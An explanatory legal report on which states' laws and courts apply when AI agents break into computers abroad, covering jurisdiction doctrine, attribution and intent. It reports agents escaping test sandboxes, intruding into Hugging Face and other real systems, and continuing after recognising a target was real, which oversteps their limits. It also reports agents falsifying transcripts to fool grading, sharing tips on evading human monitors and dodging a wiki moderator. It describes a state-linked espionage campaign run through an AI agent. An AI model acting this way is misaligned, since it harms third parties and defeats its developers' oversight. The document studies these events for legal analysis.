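# Whose law applies when an AI agent breaks into computers abroad, and how it is enforced

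## What jurisdiction means when an AI agent breaks into computers abroad

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people, things and events. It determines whose criminal law covers a computer break-in, which court may try the person responsible, and whose police may arrest them. Sántha points out in *Problems of Jurisdiction in Cybercrimes Cases* that crime was largely local until the mid-twentieth century, and one state could usually settle all of these questions alone. Computer networks changed that, and AI agents make the problem harder because a single operator can now reach machines in many countries at once with little effort.

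*BOSSAI*, a November 2026 report from the security company Acronis, describes one person who used twelve AI agents to target organisations in eleven countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. Each of those countries has victims to protect and probably a law against hacking, but none can send its police to arrest the operator unless the operator lives there.

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that plans and takes actions on computers by itself to reach a goal. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of an agent asked to arrange a holiday within a budget. The agent breaks the goal into steps, searches for hotels, buys the flights through a web browser and draws up an itinerary, with little or no human input. The operator is the person or organisation that starts and runs the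 agent. The developer is the company that made the underlying model. The two are usually unconnected, but OpenAI was both when its models escaped an internal security test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

An intrusion is access to a computer system without right, or beyond the access the owner granted. An agent that logs in to a supplier's portal with the password the supplier issued is not intruding, but it is if it then uses that login to open other customers' files. A security tester the owner has hired can break in without intruding. An agent's freedom to choose its own steps makes it useful for tasks such as booking flights, but it can also lead to an intrusion nobody asked for. If the permitted route to a goal fails, the agent may try another, which may involve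 using a stolen password.

### Three powers under one name

Lawyers use the word jurisdiction for three separate powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's power to make its law apply to conduct or persons. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is a court's power to hear a case against a defendant. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel, by arrest, search, seizure or shutdown. Some writers count only two. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024), a report by European and Chinese experts, divides the work of courts between prescription and enforcement, since judges both develop rules and apply them. The threefold division is more useful here because a court can lack power over a foreign company even where its country's law plainly covers what the company did.

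Sántha gives the example of a Hungarian national in Poland who hacks into a computer in Austria. Austrian criminal law can cover the act, and an Austrian court can try it. But Austrian police cannot go to the suspect's home in Poland, seize a laptop or order a Polish hosting company to cut off service. Polish officers have to do those things under Polish law, after Austria asks and Poland agrees. Van Benthem and colleagues state the general rule that power to prescribe does not by itself justify enforcement on another state's territory without that state's consent. Treaties can speed up this consent or give it in advance, but it is still required.

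### The grounds for applying a law abroad

A state needs a reason to apply its law across a border. To illustrate the recognised reasons, suppose Sántha's hacker starts an AI agent instead of typing the commands, and the systems involved are spread across countries, as they are in commercial services. The model's developer is in California, and the model runs in a data centre in Ireland. The agent takes over a badly secured router in Brazil and sends its traffic through it to enter a server in Austria. The server belongs to a German company and holds the records of customers in Japan.

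The first basis for jurisdiction is territory. A state may apply its law to an act that began on its soil, even if it ended elsewhere (subjective territoriality), and to an act that began elsewhere but was completed on its soil (objective territoriality). Poland has the first kind of claim and Austria the second. With an agent, Poland's claim is weaker than it looks, because although the operator started the program in Poland, the commands that broke into the server came from a machine in Ireland, and the operator may not know that Ireland was involved. Van Benthem and colleagues note that cloud services split processing across countries, which makes its location hard to establish, and that wrongdoers can choose the location to suit themselves. They see states tending to favour the place of the result, which is easier to prove and where the interest in prosecuting is usually stronger.

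The effects principle is a looser version of the territorial ground. It lets a state claim jurisdiction over conduct that has substantial consequences there, even though no element of the offence happened on its soil. Japan might rely on it on behalf of the customers. States accept the principle mainly in economic law, such as the law against cartels, and nobody has settled how large the effect must be. Because almost anything online can be said to affect almost anything else, a broad reading would give every country a claim over every serious intrusion.

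Hungary has a claim to jurisdiction because the offender is Hungarian. Poland prosecutes its citizens for acts abroad only if the act was also a crime where they did it, a condition called dual criminality, while Hungary requires only that the act be a crime under Hungarian law. A state can also claim jurisdiction because the victim is its national. Both countries' criminal codes extend this ground to companies, so a state with a similar code could act for the German firm. Article 22 of the Budapest Convention, the main cybercrime treaty, does not list victim nationality as a ground for jurisdiction but does not stop a state from using it.

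Finally, a state may punish foreigners for acts abroad against the state itself, especially its security. In Hungary this ground covers a fairly narrow set of offences against the state, while in Poland it also covers crimes against public offices and "essential economic interests", according to Sántha. An agent that broke into the company running a national power grid might fall under the Polish rule but not the Hungarian one.

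Textbooks also list universal jurisdiction, which lets any state prosecute crimes such as genocide wherever they happen. Sántha thinks it also covers hacking, in theory, because treaties require states to punish it. That seems a stretch, because those treaties require a state to prosecute when it has particular links to the crime, and a duty to punish hackers at home doesn't imply a right to punish them everywhere.

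### The *Lotus* judgment

The classic authority on jurisdiction is a case about a shipping accident. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided with the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days' imprisonment and a fine. France objected that only French courts could try him, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. In 1927 the Court found for Turkey on the president's casting vote.

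France had argued that Turkey needed a rule permitting the prosecution, and Turkey replied that it was enough that no rule forbade it. The Court agreed with Turkey about trials held at home, because international law leaves states "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws and their courts to acts abroad. But it held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless some rule permits it. Turkey had respected that limit, since the arrest took place in a Turkish port. If the *Lotus* had returned to France, Turkish law would still have applied to Demons, but Turkish police could not have gone there to arrest him.

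The judges also had narrower reasons. The deaths occurred on a Turkish ship, which they treated like Turkish territory, and courts in many countries already regarded an offence as committed at home if one of its elements, especially its effects, occurred there. The judges declined to say whether the victims' nationality alone would have been enough.

In the Lotus case, the Court rejected the argument that manslaughter cannot be located where the victim dies because an officer who causes a collision by accident has no guilty purpose aimed at that place. It answered that the law punishes such offences for their effects, and that it knew of no international rule obliging states to take a different view. On this reasoning, Austria may apply its law to an agent's intrusion even if nobody directed the agent at Austria. Whether Austrian law punishes an intrusion that no human intended is a separate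 and harder question.

Lawyers have argued over the judgment ever since, mostly over the part that favours states' freedom to act. In *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder*, Judge Loder rejected Turkey's case, as he understood it, that "every door is open unless it is closed by treaty" or custom. Van Benthem and colleagues report that his view has largely prevailed. States that extend their laws abroad now name a legal basis, they protest when others reach too far, and the accepted bases all require a real link between the state and the conduct. Serdy (2026), an international lawyer who defends the judgment, separates its broad principle (whatever is not prohibited is permitted) from its narrow ruling that a state may try an offence if one element occurred aboard its ship. The principle draws more of the criticism, but one can think the case was rightly decided without accepting it. Serdy also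 argues that much of the criticism attacks claims the judgment never made.

Treaties of 1952, 1958 and 1982 reversed the narrow ruling for collisions at sea. Now only the state whose flag the accused's ship flies, or the accused's own state, may prosecute. But in 2020 an arbitral tribunal found that both India and Italy had jurisdiction over Italian marines who had shot two Indian fishermen from an Italian ship, although the marines' immunity as state officials prevented India from prosecuting them. An intrusion looks more like the shooting than a collision, because someone acts in one place and causes harm in another.

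The dispute hardly matters for Austria, because the hacked server is a real link on any reading. It matters for Japan, and for any state whose only tie to the case is a distant consequence. The other half of the judgment, which bans states from acting on foreign soil without consent, is still law and causes investigators the most trouble.

### The places an agent case can touch

An ordinary hacking case involves the offender's country, the victim's country and perhaps a few others through which the attack was relayed. A case involving an AI agent adds the countries where the developer and the data centre are located, and it can have many more victims. Each of these states may have a ground for applying its own law, and only its authorities can seize what is on its territory.

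| Place | In the constructed case | Ground for applying that state's law | What its authorities can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Poland (a Hungarian national) | Act began there; for Hungary, the offender's nationality | The operator, the operator's devices and accounts |
| Developer | United States | Weak, unless the developer is itself a suspect | Account records, usage logs, the ability to cut off access |
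| Data centre running the model | Ireland | Arguably, act began there | The running model |
| Hijacked relay machine | Brazil | Act took effect there | Traffic records on the relay |
| Victim's server | Austria | Act took effect there | Traces of the intrusion |
| Victim company's seat | Germany | Victim's nationality | The company's staff and files |
| Affected customers | Japan | Effects or victim's nationality, both open to challenge | Witnesses and proof of loss |

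Even if the agent uses the relay only to reach other computers, entering it without its owner's permission is an intrusion in its own right, so Brazil is a victim state. Similarly, in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models got into customer environments on other AI infrastructure services, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a notice from Thailand's cyber agency. Affected customers can take the longest to identify. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it was still working out whether the intrusion involved partners' or customers' data.

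### Why the agent cannot be the defendant

The table does not include the agent itself because AI systems are not legal persons. A legal person is anyone or anything that the law treats as able to hold rights and owe duties, such as a human being or a company. The Law Commission traces many of the legal difficulties around AI partly to AI systems' lack of legal personality. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, an expert statement from July 2026 on harm that nobody caused deliberately, starts from the same premise. In the law firm Freshfields' summary of the reasoning, responsibility has to fall on others because an AI system cannot itself be liable.

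An AI agent is not a legal person, so a prosecutor cannot charge it and a court cannot summon or fine it. Ships are not legal persons in most legal systems either, but a ship has the nationality of its flag, and the judges in the 1927 Lotus case used the flag to decide which country's law applied on board. No treaty gives a program a nationality. Any ground for jurisdiction that depends on the offender's nationality must therefore rest on the person or company behind the agent, usually the operator and sometimes the developer.

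A nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion in September 2026, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents", according to Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit meritless. The plaintiff relies on a California statute, in force since January 2026, that bars those who developed, modified or used an AI from pleading that it "autonomously caused the harm", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The statute rules out that defence only in California civil cases, and defendants can still try it elsewhere.

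The rule against legal personality could change. The Law Commission calls personality for AI a potentially radical option and doubts that current systems are advanced enough to warrant it. Delaware, where more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are registered, has a draft law that would let AI agents serve as the recognised managers of a new kind of company, under state supervision. The draft had not reached the legislature by mid-November 2026, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). Such a company could sign contracts, own property and be sued, according to *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026). Even so, the legal person would be the company, not the agent. A foreign victim would gain a registered defendant with an address, but would still need to find out whether it owned anything.

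### The tasks and the tools

Work on a real case follows a rough order. Investigators establish who ran the agent, from where, and whose systems it entered. Prosecutors decide whether that was a crime, work out which countries may prosecute, and ask for the evidence that sits abroad. Someone has to stop the agent and bring the operator to court, and with an agent still running the first of those cannot wait its turn. Regulators may pursue the developer in the meantime, and victims may sue. They have these instruments:

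- National computer-crime laws define the offence that a prosecutor has to prove.
- The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, commits its parties to punish a common set of offences and to help one another investigate them.
- The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, offers a similar framework to states outside the Budapest system.
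- Mutual legal assistance is the formal procedure by which one state asks another to gather evidence for a criminal case.
- Extradition is the surrender of a suspect by one state to another for trial.
- The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, under the supervision of the European Commission's AI Office.
- A civil claim lets a victim ask a court for damages, or for an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it.

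## Establishing who ran the agent, from where, and whose systems it entered

A prosecutor cannot apply the grounds for jurisdiction without knowing where the hacked server is or who started the agent. Investigators therefore first need to establish the operator's name, nationality and location, the location of the machines that ran the agent, and the owner and country of each system it entered. They also need the operator's instructions to the agent and any permission the systems' owners had given.

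### Who holds the records

The victim's server logs list connections and commands with their times, the network addresses they came from, and the passwords or access keys used. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 such events from the July 2026 intrusion and used its own AI agents to put them in order, which took hours instead of days. Such logs are good evidence of what happened and when, but much weaker evidence of who did it, because a network address identifies only the last machine the connection passed through. OpenAI's agents, for example, worked partly through a stranger's application on a cloud service and through free public web tools.

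The operator has the instructions, the settings and the transcripts, which are full records of what each agent did. A transcript often includes the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out its next step. The chain of thought can show that an agent realised its target was real, and the instructions show exactly what the human asked for. If the developer is a separate company, it has account details and usage logs. The cloud company that rents out a machine knows which data centre the machine is in.

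An operator's transcripts still need checking against the victim's logs. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, making it look as if they had run a different command. All the falsification they saw was small in scale and meant to fool the test's automatic marking system. A defence lawyer would raise this, and would also point out that the investigators relied on AI agents they describe as often unreliable to read most of the material, that some activity was missing from their data, and that OpenAI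 could redact what they published.

Repairs can destroy evidence too. When OpenAI rebuilt an internal service in early July, the rebuild cleared the messages that agents had been leaving for one another there. OpenAI had set the old storage aside first, so it could later reconstruct the history. A small company in a hurry to get back online may not preserve its old storage.

### A deliberate attack through an agent

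Prosecutors will find it easiest to understand a case in which a person chooses the targets and uses an agent to attack them. In the Acronis case, for example, one person ran twelve agents. Anthropic had disclosed a larger case in November 2025, in its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. In September 2025 it noticed a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the group was working for the Chinese state. The group got into a small number of the organisations.

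Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, such as scouting networks, breaking in and sorting what it found. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The percentage measures labour and is of little use in assigning responsibility, since the humans picked the targets and lied to the model about the purpose of the work.

The operators used Anthropic's service, so the company could see the activity, close the accounts and warn the victims. An attacker who runs a freely downloadable model on rented machines leaves no such record with the developer. Anthropic did not name the victims or their countries, or publish the network addresses and file fingerprints that outside researchers would need to test its conclusion about China. A company's confidence is a good reason to open an investigation, but a court would want to see the evidence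 behind it.

### Agents that went beyond their task

Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target. In July 2026 the company was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym in which each agent had to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computers that were supposed to have no internet access. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI counted 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves came from that group.

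The agents got out through flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first stray file that agents left on the service to 20 April 2026 and the first message from one agent to others to 12 May. On 26 May, agents that did have web access, in an unrelated exercise, found access keys that Hugging Face users had left publicly exposed and used them to write files to the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. A prosecutor would still want to know about it, because the same operator's agents had used strangers' accounts on the same victim's service six weeks earlier.

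The July events moved fast:

- On 8 July agents regained access to the internet.
- On 9 July an agent took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running there. Modal's own platform was unaffected.
- On 10 July an agent found 14 working access keys belonging to Hugging Face users and shared them with the others.
- On 11 July an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server. Within 13 hours the agents had administrator-level control in several groups of machines.
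- By 13 July they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and copied four private code repositories.

The published numbers measure different things. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents in total, most of which never found the board. Hugging Face's 17,000 events are actions that its own systems recorded.

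OpenAI's staff designed the exercise, removed the safeguards and started the agents. They did not order the attack, but they had warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June staff on call traced a security alert to the test and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Some of the agents also noticed the problem. One reasoned that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then considered the goal. Who knew what, and when, will matter in deciding whether anyone had criminal intent.

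OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in six of them agents had entered real systems belonging to three organisations, the earliest in April. These agents did not have to break out of the test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided it, had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the agents that they had no internet access and that everything was a simulation.

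Four of the six runs hit the same organisation. The test's invented target company happened to share its name with a real website. When Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the invented company, it attacked the real one and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry that programmers use. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real machines downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company whose scanner checks new packages, and the model used passwords stolen from that scanner to go further into the company's systems. In the last incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

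Anthropic counts three victims, which is right for most purposes. An investigator working out which countries are involved would also ask who owns the other 14 machines that ran the package. Those owners may be anywhere and may not know that anything happened.

It is also unclear who the operator was. Anthropic supplied the model and the instructions, and Irregular supplied the environment with the open connection. Anthropic is making its fixes as if it alone were responsible, but that engineering approach does not settle legal responsibility. A prosecutor would need the contract and the messages between the two firms.

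Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models were doing what they had been asked and mistook real systems for simulated ones. This is fair for the runs in which the model never realised its mistake. It fits the four Opus 4.7 runs less well, because in each the model eventually recognised that the company was real and continued anyway.

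### Agents that went beyond a limited permission

OpenAI let the agents that used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers, read the web for research exercises but not post to it, Business Today (2026) reports. The agents found that they could write to the wiki anyway and used it to share answers, because their tasks had a time limit. They also swapped tips on cheating and on avoiding human monitors. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers who discovered this believe a different group of agents carried out the Hugging Face attack, since only the wiki agents had permission to use the web.

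Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, reports that agents began posting lists of links on DseWiki on 24 May 2026. On 2 June a human moderator noticed what looked like spam and cleaned it up. Activity jumped on 16 June. Three days later, agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made backup copies with names beginning ZZZ. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a last flurry on 1 and 2 July.

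Published totals for the agents' entries range from about 13,000 to 18,000. Willison's figure of roughly 13,000 covers only the week that began on 16 June. Fortune (2026) gives more than 15,000 for the whole period of about two months, counting edits that the Nightingale collective, an independent group of researchers, attributes to AI agents. The higher totals may include edits that nobody has firmly tied to an agent. A charge that depended on the number would need a count from the site's own database and a rule for deciding who made each edit.

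The evidence about the operator was also thinner than in the Hugging Face case. About half the messages carried names that pointed to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can type a name into a wiki. Better evidence came from a Reuters article, quoted by Willison, in which people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Reuters also reported that some people at the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider inquiry. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

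This may not have been an intrusion. The agents wrote to DseWiki without permission from their operator, OpenAI, but an intrusion depends on what the system's owner allows. DseWiki let any visitor edit its pages, much as Wikipedia does, and people who post nonsense on an open wiki are usually treated as nuisances rather than hackers. It is less clear whether the agents broke the site's own rules. The moderator's deletions suggest that the posts were unwelcome, and some messages discussed tampering with the site itself, which is harder to excuse.

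Reuters later described traces of the agents on sites other than DseWiki, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008, hobbyist sites and the personal websites of two Polish technology workers. The University of Toronto told Reuters that it was looking into the matter.

### Where the systems stood

The table gathers the facts that connect each case to a country. "Not public" means that the main published accounts leave the point out.

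| | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | DseWiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Noticed September 2025 | 8–13 July 2026, related activity from May | From April 2026, found in July | 24 May–2 July 2026 |
| Operator | Group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state | OpenAI | Anthropic, with Irregular | OpenAI, on the researchers' evidence |
| Operator's location | Not public | San Francisco | San Francisco (Anthropic) | San Francisco |
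| Machines running the agents | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Scale | About 30 targets, AI did 80–90% of the tactical work | About 1,200 agents in contact, 700 in the attack | Six runs | More than 15,000 edits, number of agents not public |
| Human role | Chose targets and made key decisions | Set up the test, ordered no attack | Set up the test, ordered no attack on real systems | Set research tasks, allowed reading only |
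| Systems entered or used | A few of the targets, unnamed | Hugging Face, a Modal customer, a user account at an unnamed service | Three unnamed organisations, plus 14 machines that ran the package | DseWiki and other small sites |
| Location of those systems | Not public | Four cloud regions, unnamed | Not public | Not public |
| Any system in the EU | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public, but two other sites have Polish owners |

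The last row matters most for European prosecutors and anyone hoping to use EU law, but nobody outside the companies can fill it in. In Hugging Face's case, the agents took passwords and keys from machines in four cloud regions, each a cluster of data centres in one part of the world. All four could be in the United States. If one is in Frankfurt or Dublin, an act was completed in Germany or Ireland, which would give that country's prosecutors a far stronger claim to jurisdiction than Hugging Face's Paris office could provide.

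A website's language doesn't establish where its owner or server is, either. Press reports call DseWiki a German site, but a German-language wiki can have an owner in Austria and a server in Virginia. The owners of the personal websites are Polish, so Poland could claim jurisdiction based on the victims' nationality wherever the servers are, but a claim based on territory would depend on the hosting company's records of their location.

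Hugging Face can look up its four regions in its own cloud account. The wiki's owner can ask the host. Anthropic knows the names of its three organisations and had reached two of them by 30 July. These facts are missing because the people who have them have not published them, and a prosecutor could get most of them by asking a few specific questions. The other 14 owners may be harder to identify, since the registry that distributed the package may not have kept enough information about them.

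### Five days without a suspect

Attribution, or linking an attack to whoever is responsible, failed at first in the Hugging Face case, even though the operator was one of the best-known companies in the industry and was not trying to hide. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in, but it did not know who had run the system or which model powered it. Hugging Face thought the attacker might have tricked a commercial model into ignoring its safeguards or used a freely downloadable one, either of which would have suggested a criminal.

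OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, worried that the attacker might have touched its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged odd activity on the company's own network, and staff began shutting down the test. The alert came from the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, not from the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out that they were responsible.

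The two companies linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents on 20 July by sharing their findings. OpenAI's investigators had found Hugging Face access keys among the files its agents had stored on an outside service, and they warned Hugging Face, which had already cancelled two of those keys during its own clean-up. Hugging Face told OpenAI that the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account had appeared in its investigation. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement and ten days after the first command ran on a Hugging Face server.

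Five days looks quick compared with the other accidental cases. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, and it told the affected organisations on 27 July, four days after it began its review. Neither of the two organisations it had reached had noticed anything. DseWiki's moderator was deleting pages on 2 June, but the explanation did not become public until 4 September. A victim without a security team like Hugging Face's, or one dealing with an operator that keeps quiet, might never learn who ran the agent.

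### What a victim has to decide in the meantime

A company in Hugging Face's position has to stop the intrusion without waiting to learn who was responsible. Closing the security hole, cancelling stolen keys and rebuilding machines can all erase evidence, so it makes sense to copy the affected systems first if the delay would not do too much damage. Hugging Face hired outside forensic specialists, whose copies and notes are likely to carry more weight in court than an engineer's recollection.

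Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, advised its users to replace their access keys and published an account within days. Publishing could have alerted an attacker who was still active elsewhere, but it also prompted OpenAI's enquiry. The police report gave the authorities a dated complaint in case the operator never came forward. When a victim does not know where the attacker is, the police at home are the obvious place to start, because they can pass a request abroad and the victim has no power to demand records from a foreign company.

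Striking back is a bad idea, as this case shows. Hugging Face might have used the logs to trace some of the attack to an application on Modal, but that application belonged to another victim. Breaking into it to find the culprit would have been a second intrusion, possibly in another country.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen passwords and the attacker's data in-house, which makes it easier to show later that nobody altered the evidence.

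After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. In many countries the police can pursue a case even if the victim forgives the operator, and Hugging Face could not forgive the operator on behalf of Modal's customer.

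### What the operator had to report

OpenAI's announcement may have been voluntary. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, asked whether the incident fell under the three American state laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report accidents: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The laws share a definition of "critical safety incident" with four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so those categories did not apply.

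That leaves incidents in which a model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena thought the incident might meet the testing condition, because ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking, not deceit. They were unsure whether the incident involved deception, partly because the public did not yet know in July whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest part to show. They concluded that it is "far from clear" that the laws applied, but did not rule it out.

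Later evidence has shifted the balance a little. Wijk and colleagues reported in August that agents had researched how to falsify or delete their own transcripts, and that some had succeeded. That looks like deception, but the agents were trying to mislead the test's marking system, and a lawyer for OpenAI could argue that a marking system is neither a control nor a monitor. The question of catastrophic risk also remains. Anthropic's incidents fit the category even less well, because its models used a connection that humans had left open by mistake.

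Arnold and Llerena note that even a mandatory report would have contained little more than a date and a short summary. It would have gone to a state authority, which might not have been able to tell Hugging Face's lawyers or a foreign prosecutor much. The duty to report falls on developers, so a business that rents a model and loses control of its agent does not have to report the incident under these laws. Arnold and Llerena want the laws to cover serious losses of control even when nobody is harmed, and to let officials demand details afterwards. They would also let governments share what they learn with close allies.

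## Deciding whether the intrusion is a crime

Once investigators know who ran an agent and which systems it entered, a prosecutor has to decide whether anyone committed an offence. This comes before the choice of country, because criminal jurisdiction is the power to apply a criminal law, and a court has nothing to try if that law does not punish what happened. The answer also affects cooperation between states. Under the rule of dual criminality, a state will normally refuse to surrender a suspect, and may refuse to collect evidence, if the act would not be a crime under its own law. Regis (2026), in *Dual criminality in the digital age*, gives the example of a Rwandan phishing investigation that needs evidence from Germany, which could refuse the request if German law does not punish the same preparatory acts.

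### What the Budapest Convention asks for

Article 2 of the Budapest Convention requires each party to criminalize access to all or part of a computer system if the offender acts "intentionally" and "without right". The offender need not steal or damage anything. A party may add conditions, for instance that the offender got past a security measure or had a dishonest purpose. The drafters left the meaning of "intentionally" to national law, so two countries can both comply with the treaty and still disagree about whether the same person committed a crime.

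Article 12 requires each party to be able to hold a company liable when someone in a leading position commits the offence for the company's benefit. The same applies when poor supervision by such a person allows someone under the company's authority to commit the offence for its benefit. The liability can be criminal, civil or administrative.

The rule on poor supervision applies only if a natural person, meaning a human being, committed the offence that better supervision would have prevented. An AI agent is not a natural person, so Article 12 as drafted does not cover a company that let a test run out of control through poor supervision if its staff committed no offence.

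### How national laws define the guilty mind

Lawyers grade states of mind. A person intends a result if they aim at it, is reckless if they knowingly take an unjustified risk of it, and is negligent if they fail to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. The table compares which state of mind the treaty and four national laws require.

| | Main provisions | State of mind about the access | Role of recklessness | Other conditions | Companies |
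|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | Articles 2 and 12 | Intention, as each state defines it | None required | States may require a breach of security or a dishonest purpose | Must face some form of liability |
| United States | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intention | Counts for damage that follows an intentional, unauthorised access | Offender obtains information or causes damage | Criminally liable for employees' offences at work |
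| United Kingdom | Computer Misuse Act 1990, sections 1, 3 and 3ZA | Intention, plus knowledge that the access is unauthorised | Counts for harm caused by an act the offender knows is unauthorised | Offender makes a computer perform a function | Criminally liable, mostly through the acts of senior people |
| Germany | Criminal Code, section 202a | Intention, including conditional intent | None as such | Data has special protection and the offender overcomes it | Administrative fines only |
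| France | Penal Code, article 323-1 | Offender knows they have no right to enter or to stay | None for the basic offence | None | Criminally liable for acts of their organs or representatives |

Conditional intent is a German concept with no exact English equivalent. A person has it if they see that a result is possible and accept it, even if they would have preferred to avoid it. Someone who sees the same risk but seriously trusts that the result will not happen is only negligent, and section 202a does not punish negligence. An English or American lawyer would call some cases of conditional intent recklessness.

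Britain has two offences that cover recklessness. Section 3 covers a person who recklessly impairs a computer's operation, and section 3ZA covers reckless acts that cause serious damage, or a significant risk of it, to things such as the economy or human welfare. The recklessness concerns the harm that follows, and both offences apply only if the person knows at the time that the act is unauthorised. A researcher who starts a test on the company's own machines, believing that it will stay there, does not know of any unauthorised act.

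*OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a commentary by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, similarly concludes that the intent requirement in section 1, the basic hacking offence, does not appear to fit what OpenAI described. It identifies a possible gap in the law and raises the question of whether Parliament should make it an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system capable of causing real harm.

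### Applying the rules to the three kinds of incident

A deliberate attack through an agent is a crime under all four national laws. The operators in the Acronis case and the espionage campaign chose the targets themselves. In *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), lawyers at the American firm Alston & Bird expect courts to treat the agent in such a case as a tool that does not break the link between the person's intention and the break-in. The model's developer has committed no offence merely because a customer misused the model, since the developer did not intend the attack or know about it.

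It is harder to decide whether an intrusion is a crime when the operator's instructions were vague. Suppose an operator tells an agent to find a competitor's prices "by whatever means", and the agent logs in with a stolen password. Alston & Bird's lawyers would ask how predictable the intrusion was and whether the operator deliberately avoided finding out how the agent worked. British law helps the prosecutor because section 1 does not require the offender to have a particular computer in mind. If the operator meant the agent to break in somewhere, it is no defence that the agent chose the computer.

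OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents both went beyond their tasks. Alston & Bird's lawyers think intent is much harder to prove when nobody could reasonably have anticipated what an agent did. A prosecutor would have a weaker case against Anthropic than against OpenAI, because staff who believe that their agent can reach only a simulated company do not intend to enter a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real, but no law in the table treats what a model recognises as something the people who started it knew.

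The legal position changes when a human learns of the intrusion. French law punishes fraudulently staying in a computer system as well as fraudulently entering it. In 2015 France's highest court upheld the conviction of a blogger who had found a public agency's documents through a search engine. The access itself was not a crime because a fault had left the documents open, but the blogger kept copying them after realising that the site was meant to be restricted. By the same logic, an operator who learns that an agent is inside a stranger's server and lets it continue may be committing an offence from that moment, even if the intrusion began innocently.

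### The argument that nobody intended the access

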